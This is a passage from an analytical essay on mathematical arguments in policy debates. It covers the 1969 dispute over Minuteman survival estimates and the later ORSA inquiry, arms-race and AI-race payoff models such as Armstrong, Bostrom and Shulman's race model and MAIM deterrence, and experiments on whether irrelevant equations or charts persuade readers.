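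The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, took up the idea in a speech in May. He estimated that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1975, according to a report in New Zealand's Press, *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). He assumed the Soviet Union would have 500 SS-9s with three warheads each, when it had a little over 200 and was still experimenting with triple warheads.

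George Rathjens, who had evaluated weapons for the government and now opposed Safeguard, estimated that a quarter or more of the Minuteman force would survive. Wohlstetter and the Defense Department estimated 5 percent. For a force of 1,000 missiles, the estimates differed by at least 200.

### Where the two figures came from

Suppose a warhead works with probability *r*, and a working warhead destroys its target silo with probability *k*. If *n* warheads attack a silo independently, it survives with probability (1 − *rk*)ⁿ. With Foster's 1,500 warheads and 1,000 silos, 500 silos receive two warheads and 500 receive one. If *r* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.95, a silo has a 24 percent chance of surviving one warhead and about a 6 percent chance of surviving two. On average, 149 silos survive, or 15 percent.

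If the attacker can detect every failure and send a replacement, all 1,200 working warheads reach their intended targets, with at least one on every silo, and only about 41 silos survive. The table also includes a less deadly warhead. According to Doty, Wohlstetter assumed a kill probability of 95 percent, but the other probabilities are invented, so the table illustrates the dispute but does not reconstruct either man's calculations.

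| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Survivors if the attacker replaces every failure | Survivors if he replaces none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 24% |

Two changes of assumption are enough to go from about 5 percent to about 25 percent, and neither requires anyone to make a mistake.

The difference between kill probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 is also smaller than it looks. Analysts usually measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. If *R* is the distance at which an explosion destroys a silo, a standard formula gives the kill probability as 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²). For a probability of 0.95, *R* must be about 2.08 times the CEP, and for 0.80 about 1.52 times. A 36 percent larger CEP therefore lowers the probability from 0.95, in the top row of the table, to 0.80, in the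 bottom row. In 1969 the debaters were guessing the accuracy of Soviet warheads six years ahead, when nobody outside the Soviet Union knew whether those warheads would exist. *R* was uncertain too, since it depends on the size of the explosion and the strength of the silo.

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, another opponent, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1969 that the calculations differed only in their assumptions about accuracy, silo hardness and Soviet targeting. Rathjens later said the same of his quarrel with Wohlstetter, calling the mathematics "essentially trivial". Doty thought high school mathematics was enough. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, set out to reconstruct the competing estimates, which suggests that the assumptions were not easy to recover from the testimony.

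The two sides fought hardest over the assumption of reprogramming. Wohlstetter testified that there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of doing it, while Rathjens knew of no basis for believing that either country did it. Foster himself said that the Pentagon had considered such a scheme for Minuteman and rejected it. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the government on strategic weapons for over a decade, thought it feasible in principle but hard to rely on. In a letter published in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), he wrote that an SS-9 might need hours of mechanical adjustment before it could attack new targets, and that the attacker might have to compute hundreds of flight paths within seconds.

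If Garwin were planning a Soviet first strike, he would want enough warheads to put two on every silo. With the invented figures above, two per silo leaves about 6 percent of the silos standing and requires no reprogramming, but it takes 667 SS-9s instead of 500.

Rathjens did make mistakes. He said Wohlstetter had assumed the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, but Wohlstetter had apparently allowed that 15 percent of the failures could not be replaced. In the example above, that allowance raises the number of surviving silos from about 41 to about 65. Howard Margolis, an analyst who wrote a long account of the debate, thought Rathjens had overstated how safe Minuteman would be under very conservative assumptions, but added that Rathjens publicly retreated two months before the vote.

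### The question the numbers left out

Even a correct survival figure would have given senators little help in deciding whether to buy Safeguard. Below a certain number of SS-9s, enough Minuteman missiles survive without any defence, and above some larger number, the attackers overwhelm the defence. Safeguard helps only when the number of SS-9s falls between these two limits, a range that Garwin and Doty both thought was narrow.

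Suppose, for illustration, that Safeguard could offset 100 extra Soviet warheads, or about 33 SS-9 missiles carrying three warheads each. If the Soviet Union built 50 SS-9s a year, as the administration supposed, its force would grow from too small to require Safeguard to too large for Safeguard to counter in about eight months. The system also depended on large, exposed radars. Only two of them protected any Minuteman missiles, so an attacker could aim at the radars first.

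Doty noticed that the case for Safeguard was strongest if the Soviets had about 500 SS-9s. Survival figures for 300, 500 and 800 missiles would have given senators a much better idea of what they were buying. In 1970 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird conceded that the threat could prove "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle".

Panofsky complained to the committee that the argument over survival figures had obscured more important issues, including how uncertain the forecast of Soviet missiles was and how few interceptors Safeguard would have. In August 1969 Nixon won the critical Senate test vote by 51 to 50.

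### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The Federation reports that in his letter he stressed the vulnerability of Minuteman and said the society need not consider the whole range of issues. The council agreed three days later. The scientists under scrutiny, who were not members, declined to take part in an inquiry by a society to which Wohlstetter, their chief opponent, belonged.

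The society gave the whole September 1971 issue of its journal to the result, *Guidelines for the practice of operations research* (1971). The guidelines themselves take up about ten pages and cover an analyst's duties to clients and the public. Even hostile readers mostly thought them sensible, and the GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, attached them to a report on computer war games. The trouble came from a 63-page appendix on the ABM debate, which praised Wohlstetter's calculations and severely criticised those of Rathjens. The columnist Joseph Alsop told newspaper readers that the society had found Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards".

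The appendix dealt almost entirely with whether Minuteman was in danger. It examined this question with great care and disputed Rathjens's reading of a Pentagon chart, though Margolis says the supposed misreading did not affect Rathjens's estimate. Near the end, the appendix acknowledged that nobody had properly examined how much defence Minuteman needed given the other American forces that would survive, and called this "a basic failure to deal with a most fundamental issue". Garwin counted less than two pages on that issue.

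Those pages contain some of the clearest reasoning in the affair. According to the committee, a case for defending Minuteman had to show at least that the surviving American forces would be too weak without the defence and strong enough with it. Even a case that met this test would only be an "existence proof" of one way to keep the deterrent credible, because another way might be better. If the committee had started from this standard, it would have had to judge the administration's arguments as strictly as those of its critics.

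The committee was lenient about what Safeguard's supporters had to prove. It excused Wohlstetter's reprogramming assumption because he had not claimed either country could do it yet, and then spent nine pages suggesting how it might work. Another disputed tactic was "pin-down", in which submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos while other warheads hit the bomber bases. The committee told the doubters to consider every reasonable version of the tactic and "demonstrate that none of them will succeed". Garwin thought this was backwards, because nobody had yet proposed one reasonable version.

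### Protests and defences

Five members of the society's council opposed publication in a signed statement, objecting to its "quasi-judicial" role. The Federation gives the vote as eight to five and says that two of the eight had helped to draft the report. Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested in a letter to the *Boston Globe* and threatened to resign if most members approved of the council's action. The Federation also reports that Howard Berger, one of the committee's six members, had been a Defense Department official during the debate, and that Rathjens had once removed him from a position of responsibility at another institute. The Federation is a partisan source, but its claims about Berger are specific.

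Douglas Brooks, an operations researcher who liked the guidelines, made the best technical objection. He accused the committee of choosing the wrong framework for its analysis, the worst mistake in his own profession. Minuteman's vulnerability was calculated to help planners decide how much protection to add. Once the committee lost sight of that purpose, small differences between the calculations had no real significance.

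The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, replied to Brooks that the committee couldn't have examined every aspect of American defence, and that professional bodies may criticise work by non-members. He said nobody would object if statisticians criticised the methods of Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour. Doty had said that none of the accused considered himself to be engaged in operational research, but the journal's editor pointed out that Rathjens had listed "operations analysis" as a specialty in a directory of scientists since 1955. Davis and Schilling found the committee's analysis highly instructive. Robert Machol, the society's president during the affair, wrote in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, that the Senate debate was salutary because it was the first time the public had seen the technological arguments fully explored.

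The committee's fussiness had some value. Because Wohlstetter and Rathjens had given numbers, other people could trace their disagreement to particular assumptions and catch errors.

### Mathematics or position

Almost any engineer could have done the sums, so mathematics can't explain why the Senate listened to these men. Both sides were asking for deference to experience. Wohlstetter had a reputation from RAND and the support of a lobbying committee under Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. The opponents had a Nobel laureate, Hans Bethe, and several former presidential science advisers. The Federation opened its newsletter with a list of their old jobs, and Garwin wrote that a congressman would do better to trust an honest personal judgement from someone he respected than the product of a bureaucracy.

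Patronage also affected the debate in less visible ways. In early 1969 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, wrote that his department would contact scientists who might publish articles in favour of Sentinel and give them "all possible assistance". Some of the relevant information was classified, so opponents without access couldn't fully test the official assumptions. Morse feared the public would conclude from the society's report that people with access to secrets must always be right about the assumptions.

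Garwin had seen a customer's preferences limit an analysis before it started. He wrote that Pentagon analysts spent years comparing mixes of forces for hunting submarines but almost completely neglected mines. They also compared radars for blind bombing but ignored the possibility of bombing by accurate navigation. The neglected options were often less attractive to the armed services. A comparison can be free of errors and still leave out the best option, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission.

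The numbers had more influence on what people argued about once the speakers had an audience. Journalists could report a dispute over a survival percentage, and a professional society could judge whether the figure was right. Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House counsellor, wrote to Machol that the society had performed "a magnificent service" and that experts would now be more careful in front of Congress. Doty feared that fewer experts would be willing to appear.

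Doty also said that, among people he knew, almost everyone who had supported the ABM liked the report and everyone who had opposed the ABM was critical. Several people with policy experience in other fields, who knew little about missile defence, read it carefully and thought the committee had made a strong case against the scientists. These are one critic's impressions of his acquaintances, but this last group had no stake in the dispute, and they were persuaded by a detailed audit of calculations that hardly addressed whether Safeguard would work.

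## Payoff tables in arguments about arms races and AI races

The senators who argued over missile survival in 1969 could at least ask how accurate a Soviet warhead was. A payoff table for an arms race depends on how much each government values each outcome, which can't be measured on a test range. The person who writes the table usually supplies these numbers, and a single one can determine which policy the table supports.

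### One number in a small table

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build more weapons or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each country's best outcome, worth 5, is to arm while its rival holds back, which leaves the rival with 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily for no advantage. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

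| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to arm, although both would prefer the top left cell, where both hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

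Now lower the 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by arming, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual arming is still an equilibrium too, because a country that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from arming, so A should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/2.

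If inspectors confirm that B has held back, A has enough reason to do the same in the second game but not in the first. In the first game, diplomats need a penalty instead. A treaty that reduced a lone violator's payoff by 3 would lower it from 5 to 2, so governments can change some of these numbers as well as estimate them.

With other payoffs for arming alone, the same algebra gives the confidence that A needs.

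| Payoff from arming alone | How likely B must be to hold back before A should |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 33% |
| 2 | over 50% |
| 2.5 | over 67% |
| 2.9 | over 91% |
| more than 3 | no probability is high enough |

Whether mutual restraint can last depends on whether a government would rather have supremacy or a shared peace, and we can ask that without a payoff table. The arithmetic is useful for showing that a government which only slightly prefers peace needs to be almost certain that its rival will also show restraint.

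### How the dilemma came to stand for nuclear rivalry

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma, and their fellow mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. Two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If both keep silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets ten. The political theorist Amadae (2015) writes in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of her book on game theory and politics, that nuclear rivalry was the first concrete problem game theorists thought the dilemma fitted.

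Amadae imagines five prisoners who face the same possible prison sentences. A commando keeps silent out of honour, and a team member does so because silence is best for the pair. A third keeps silent because he expects someone who reasons as he does to reach the same decision. The "assurance seeker" would keep silent if she were sure of her partner, but she confesses because she is afraid of serving ten years alone. The fifth confesses whatever his partner does, and most game theorists endorse only his reasoning.

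Game theorists usually reply that payoffs include everything a player cares about, so years in prison are not payoffs, and the assurance seeker is playing the second game above. That is fair, but it means that nobody can tell which game two people are playing from their possible prison sentences, or which game two countries are playing from the number of missiles they have.

*Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae 2018) reproduces an arms-race payoff table that uses words instead of numbers. If both countries disarm, they get peace, and if both arm, they get "precarity". If only one arms, it gets dominance and the other gets submission. The table is a prisoner's dilemma only if both governments prefer dominance to peace, and Amadae points out that this preference suits an aggressor.

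Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, says the economist Thomas Schelling first supposed that both superpowers wanted to coexist, then chose the prisoner's dilemma over an assurance game because the stakes were so high and neither side could be sure of the other's intentions. But doubt about a rival's intentions does not by itself turn one game into the other. In the assurance game, doubt lowers *p*, and a frightened government may still arm. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, though, reassurance could persuade it not to.

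Schelling wanted to defend mutual assured destruction, the policy of keeping enough weapons safe from attack to destroy the other side in return. Critics asked why a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack would carry out its threat, since killing millions of foreigners would no longer protect anybody. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle with the same structure. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, so tomorrow you will have no reason to. The puzzle is whether you can intend to drink it when you know this.

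Amadae argues that strategists who accepted this reasoning could make their threats believable only by preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. President Jimmy Carter made such preparations official policy in 1980. But her own history gives reasons to doubt that game theory did much to bring about that policy. American war plans had included most of the relevant military targets since 1962, and Nixon signed an important forerunner of Carter's directive in 1974. She traces Carter's change of mind to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary in 1974. Another historian, Brian Auten, thinks Carter's team learned hard facts about Soviet power. Officials may have adopted the policy for other reasons and found the theory congenial.

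Evidence about Soviet and American aims could have changed the payoff table. According to an abstract from *Prisoners of Reason*, Kavka recommended in 1980 that the United States show by its conduct that it wanted to cooperate in avoiding nuclear war, and so did not have the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae believes that by the late 1960s both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, and that these forces and the first arms-limitation agreement had removed any trace of the dilemma.

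Albert Wohlstetter, who had criticized the vulnerability of bomber bases at RAND, disputed the doctrine that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces and then overbuilt in response. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), he asked whether "arms" meant budgets, launchers, warheads or total explosive power, and found that most American measures had fallen since about 1960 while the Soviet ones rose. Critics replied that he had picked dates that suited him. Anyone who labels a row of a payoff table "arm" must also choose what "arms" means, and that choice is a bridge assumption connecting the table to the world.

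### Rapoport, Green and Blackett

Game theory met few objections while analysts applied it to military tactics, according to *Explaining the Long Peace*. The backlash came when strategists applied it to questions of war and peace. Some leading game theorists joined in, including Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who ran prisoner's dilemma experiments himself. Patrick Blackett, who had helped found operational research, was another critic. In a 1961 essay on American defence thinking he complained, as Doty did later, that nuclear strategists had no real operations to study, and he thought game theory had done military thought more harm than good.

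To calculate the best policy, a strategist needs a probability and a value for each outcome of a nuclear war. Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) argues that nobody has a sound way to get either, so strategists put in their own numbers and may never have to defend them. Rapoport wanted conscience to have a central place in such decisions. He also thought the prisoner's dilemma was a warning about strategic reasoning, since two players who both reason without error end up worse off than two who trust each other. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described game theory as claiming to bring international conflict within sight of "the serene infallibility of equations".

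An exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books (1970) includes the complaint that game theorists draw nearly all their examples from simple self-interest, but the notation doesn't require this. If each country adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of its rival's, then in the first table above, holding back when the other holds back is worth 3 + 3*w*, and arming alone is still worth 5. If *w* is above 2/3, each country does best by holding back whatever the other does. The table can therefore include concern for the enemy, but only as a number that somebody has to choose.

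Repeating a game also changes the players' incentives. Simpson credits Rapoport with Tit for Tat, a strategy that won two computer tournaments. A player who uses it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two Tit for Tat players have no reason to deviate if the chance of another round is always at least 2/3. Trade negotiators may meet that condition, but governments cannot count on another round after a full nuclear exchange.

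Wohlstetter answered Rapoport in an essay, "Sin and Games in America". His general answer to such critics was that they had the wrong target. In 1968 he wrote that studies like his own made little or no use of game theory, and guessed that it played a larger part in academic journals. His bomber study supports him, but his answer doesn't defend anyone who really did settle a policy with a payoff table. He also conceded something close to Rapoport's complaint, writing that economists like to assume a person can rank all possible outcomes, but that not even individuals can really do so, let alone nations.

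The political scientist Philip Green made the case against the strategists most fully in *Deadly Logic* (1966), but much of it already appears in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an earlier essay in the magazine *Dissent*. Green remarks there that a conclusion seems more substantial when someone has calculated it from premises than when he offers it as his opinion. But "assumptions are personal opinions too", he writes, until their author gives a reason to believe them. If a calculation includes only the national values that deterrence serves, deterrence will come out as the rational policy.

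Green's best example is an experiment in which Schelling asked pairs of people, who could not communicate, to divide $100 into two piles. They got the money if their divisions matched, and most chose an even split. Schelling drew on such results to suggest that the superpowers might also reach unspoken agreements, for example by treating the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them as an obvious place to stop. Green replied that Schelling's volunteers shared a culture, played for trivial stakes and were not enemies. Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments with something like real hostility and tentatively reached the opposite conclusions. Green asked why anyone should trust one set of experiments over the other as a guide to Moscow and Washington.

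He also quotes a claim that game theory shows it is in America's interest for Russia to have a retaliatory force that nobody can destroy, and that this can be rigorously proved. The argument can be made without mathematics, since a government whose missiles will survive an attack has no need to fire them at the first alarm. A proof adds little for readers who already accept that, and it doesn't address the objection that the Russian government wants to conquer its neighbours while those missiles protect it.

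Defenders of payoff tables can reply that a table, like the umbrella sums, shows opponents where they differ. Two people arguing about an arms race may find that they disagree only about whether a government would give up a shared peace for supremacy. The economist Eric Rasmusen, answering critics who objected that small changes in assumptions produce big changes in conclusions, said that the basic parts of game theory apply to a wide variety of situations. If changing one payoff from 5 to 2 reverses the recommended policy, researchers know that this payoff deserves study.

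The reply holds only if someone publishes the other table. A reader who sees only the 5 cannot tell that it matters more than the 0. Wohlstetter recommended a stricter practice for systems analysis, in which analysts choose doubtful assumptions in favour of the option they expect to lose. If that option still loses, the doubts don't matter. An author who recommends building weapons in an arms race would therefore start with the lowest plausible payoff for arming alone and check whether the recommendation still holds.

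### A model of the AI race

Some writers about AI expect a race in which companies or states neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a race in more detail than a two-by-two table. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

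A team gets 1 if it wins the race without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

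Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
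| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do. Surprisingly, information can also add to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams lower the risk in only one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because they make it less likely that a weak team wins by gambling. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

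Here the mathematics adds to the verbal argument. Most people could guess that hostile rivals will cut corners, but few would guess that learning about one another increases the risk, or that adding teams can raise the risk in some cases and lower it in others. The model provides no evidence that real laboratories resemble its teams. Armstrong and colleagues chose the payoffs for a deliberately simple set-up and fitted none of them to data. They suggested, however, that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest column, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.

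The score *c* − *s* assumes that every precaution is a handicap, and this assumption should be tested. In an online discussion titled *AI arms race*, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all. If so, teams would take some precautions out of self-interest, and the race would be less dangerous than the table suggests. Records of which tests delayed a product and which prevented an expensive failure would help show how often each happens. The table also doesn't justify laboratories hiding their progress. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust and agreements that would lower enmity.

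### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, borrows its central idea from nuclear deterrence. The authors call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Since each state expects this, none will try. They say this already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

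The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is more believable in one way than the threat of nuclear revenge, because sabotage might still benefit the saboteur when the time came to carry it out, by stopping the project. Whether it is worth doing depends on four quantities. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and thinks the rival's project has a 50 percent chance of achieving it. Sabotage would work with probability 0.6, and the expected loss from retaliation is 20. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which is more than the 20 expected from retaliation. If it would work with probability only 0.3, it prevents an expected loss of 15, so a sensible government would leave the project alone, and a rival that knew this would not be deterred.

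These numbers are invented, and the published argument relies mainly on the comparison with nuclear weapons, which critics dispute. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in 2025 that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because it calls for attacks on a country that has not attacked anyone. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that states would struggle to observe how close a rival was to superintelligence. Arnold's point applies to the 50 percent in the calculation above. A government that put it at 5 percent would stay quiet too long, and one that put it at 95 percent might bomb a data centre that posed no threat.

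Writing out the sum separates objections that the phrase "mutual assured" combines, though it does not settle who is right. Intelligence agencies could study how well they can monitor foreign laboratories, and engineers could estimate how quickly a damaged project would recover. The harm from retaliation is harder to estimate, since it depends on how a nuclear-armed government would react to something that has never happened.

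### The race as a problem of trust

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also expect a race to raise the risk of war between great powers and of a system that its makers cannot control. Each state would then prefer that nobody race, and would race only because it doubted the other's restraint. These preferences have the structure of an assurance game.

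In effect, they argue that the 5 should be lower. Suppose a country that races alone has a probability *L* of losing control of its system, in which case it gets 0 instead of 5. Its expected payoff is 5 × (1 − *L*), which falls below 3 when *L* is above 0.4. At *L* = 0.6 it is 2. If the same 0.6 risk applies when both race, their payoff falls from 1 to 0.4, and each country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 29 percent likely to do so. The threshold for *L* is much lower for people who regard losing control as far worse than submission. If they count it as −10, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once *L* passes about 0.13.

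These payoffs at least come from an argument, but one of its steps is open to doubt. A system can be powerful enough to defeat an enemy and still do what its owner wants, so an advocate of racing can accept the first belief and reject the conclusion about control. Nobody has measured *L* for a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists.

The two governments may also disagree about *L*. Suppose A's leaders put it at 0.1 and B's leaders put it at 0.6, with loss of control worth 0 to both. For A, racing alone is worth 4.5, more than it would get if both held back, so A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but if A races, B gets 0.4 by racing and 0 by holding back. The only equilibrium is for both to race, even though B believes it is in a trust dilemma. Calls to pace AI development together run into this problem if any important rival thinks the danger is small. Inspections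 would not help, because A would race even if it knew B was holding back. B would do better to show A's leaders its evidence about the danger.

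## Experiments on readers who cannot check the mathematics

Critics of formal policy arguments often assume that mathematics impresses people who cannot follow it. The judges in the Collins case assumed this about jurors, and Jacob Schwartz about readers of science, but none of them had measured it. Researchers have since run a handful of experiments, mostly with online volunteers who read and rated a short text.

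### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to think his new colleagues sometimes used mathematics just to make a paper look impressive. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether this works. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 50 cents each for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research reports.

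Participants read the abstracts of two real, well-cited papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia's Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white Americans looking for work. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence gave an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had taken it from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols had nothing to do with either abstract. Participants then rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

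The table shows how many points higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. Each abstract included the equation for half the participants, so a general preference for one topic largely cancels out. The last column is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations, and gives a rough idea of how far chance could have moved each average.

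| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The average gain was small compared with how much participants differed. If the individual gains followed a bell curve, about 59 people in 100 would have preferred the abstract with the equation, compared with 50 by chance. Participants who had read over 100 research reports gave the equation at least as much extra credit as those who had read 10 to 100. This is worrying for officials who read many reports but little mathematics.

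Eriksson did not test why the fields differed, and he notes that something other than mathematical training may explain the difference. Readers of his extra sentence not only saw an equation but also learned that the researchers had developed a model, so some may have given credit for extra work. A third version with an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words would have helped to separate this effect from that of the equation.

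The linguist Mark Liberman discussed the experiment in Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, where one reader defended the participants. She wrote that in some fields an abstract mentions a surprising result that the paper then presents, so a reader might reasonably be curious about how anyone could fit such a model to such a subject. Another reader doubted that participants paid 50 cents would take the task very seriously. Liberman thought the experiment showed that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it, but not that this effect has much influence on what the public believes about science.

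Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest support comes from an earlier experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations with neuroscience more satisfying, whereas neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. Liberman adds that people who had taken a college course in neuroscience were still swayed.

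### Charts and a chemical formula

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, then at Cornell University, published a study of whether scientific-looking decoration makes people believe claims about a drug. In their first experiment, participants read that a new medicine cut the share of people catching a cold from 87 to 47 percent, and some also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. Without the chart, 10 of 31 people said the medicine did not really reduce illness, compared with 1 of 29 who saw it. The chart was also persuasive in a second experiment with 56 students, and adding the chemical formula C21H29FO5 had a similar effect in a third. Tal and Wansink concluded that the charts worked because people associate them with science.

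Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart might simply have helped people understand the numbers. They repeated the first experiment once and the second three times, with 623 participants, and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 patients who would otherwise catch a cold, and said how many would still catch one after taking the drug. If the drug lowered the rate of colds from 87 to 47 percent, the best answer is 11, because 47/87 of 20 is about 10.8.

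The chart did not make the drug more convincing in any of Dragicevic and Jansen's four experiments. In the first, 90 percent of people who read only the text said the drug worked, compared with 87 percent of those who also saw the chart. In the last, which recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, as Tal and Wansink had, the chart made people more sceptical. Dragicevic and Jansen estimate from all four experiments that the chart probably helped understanding slightly and very likely reduced persuasion.

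Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. The original result may have depended on a small group of unusually doubtful readers. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, readers who saw no chart gave the drug an average of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 9, while the corresponding group in the first repeat of that experiment gave it 6.5. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's work as the study's only replication and records it as a failure. They did not repeat the experiment with the chemical formula, which resembles an equation more than the material in the other two experiments does.

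Their main lesson is that an experimenter who wants to show that charts mislead people must also show that the charts don't inform them, since a reader who understands a drug better because of a chart has a good reason to change their mind. The same applies to mathematics. Eriksson's experiment does well by this standard, because an equation about reaction times cannot teach readers anything about food sharing. But this also makes it unlike most policy arguments, where the mathematics has something to do with the subject.

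### Biologists and officials

Equations can also put readers off. In a 2012 study, the biologists Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson compared the number of equations in 649 papers on ecology and evolution with the number of times other researchers had cited each paper. Papers had 28 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page of the main text. Most of the drop came from papers that contained no theory of their own, which cited a paper 35 percent less often for each additional equation per page. Equations in an appendix did not reduce citations.

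Fawcett and Higginson could not assign equations to papers at random, so papers with many equations may also have had narrower subjects. Even if the equations did drive readers away, that would be compatible with Eriksson's result, because his participants had to score both abstracts, while a biologist can admire a difficult paper and then cite an easier one. A busy official may likewise never open a formal paper and still be impressed by the claim that somebody has proved the point.

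Most experiments with officials have used statistics rather than theorems or equations. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers and aid workers at development-bank workshops to revise their beliefs about a programme after seeing new results. Participants gave good news more weight than bad news and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found that staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid department interpreted data less accurately when it concerned minimum wages than when the same numbers concerned a skin cream. The staff's errors tended to favour their own political views. Officials may therefore overlook the uncertainty around numbers they like and misread those that conflict with their views.

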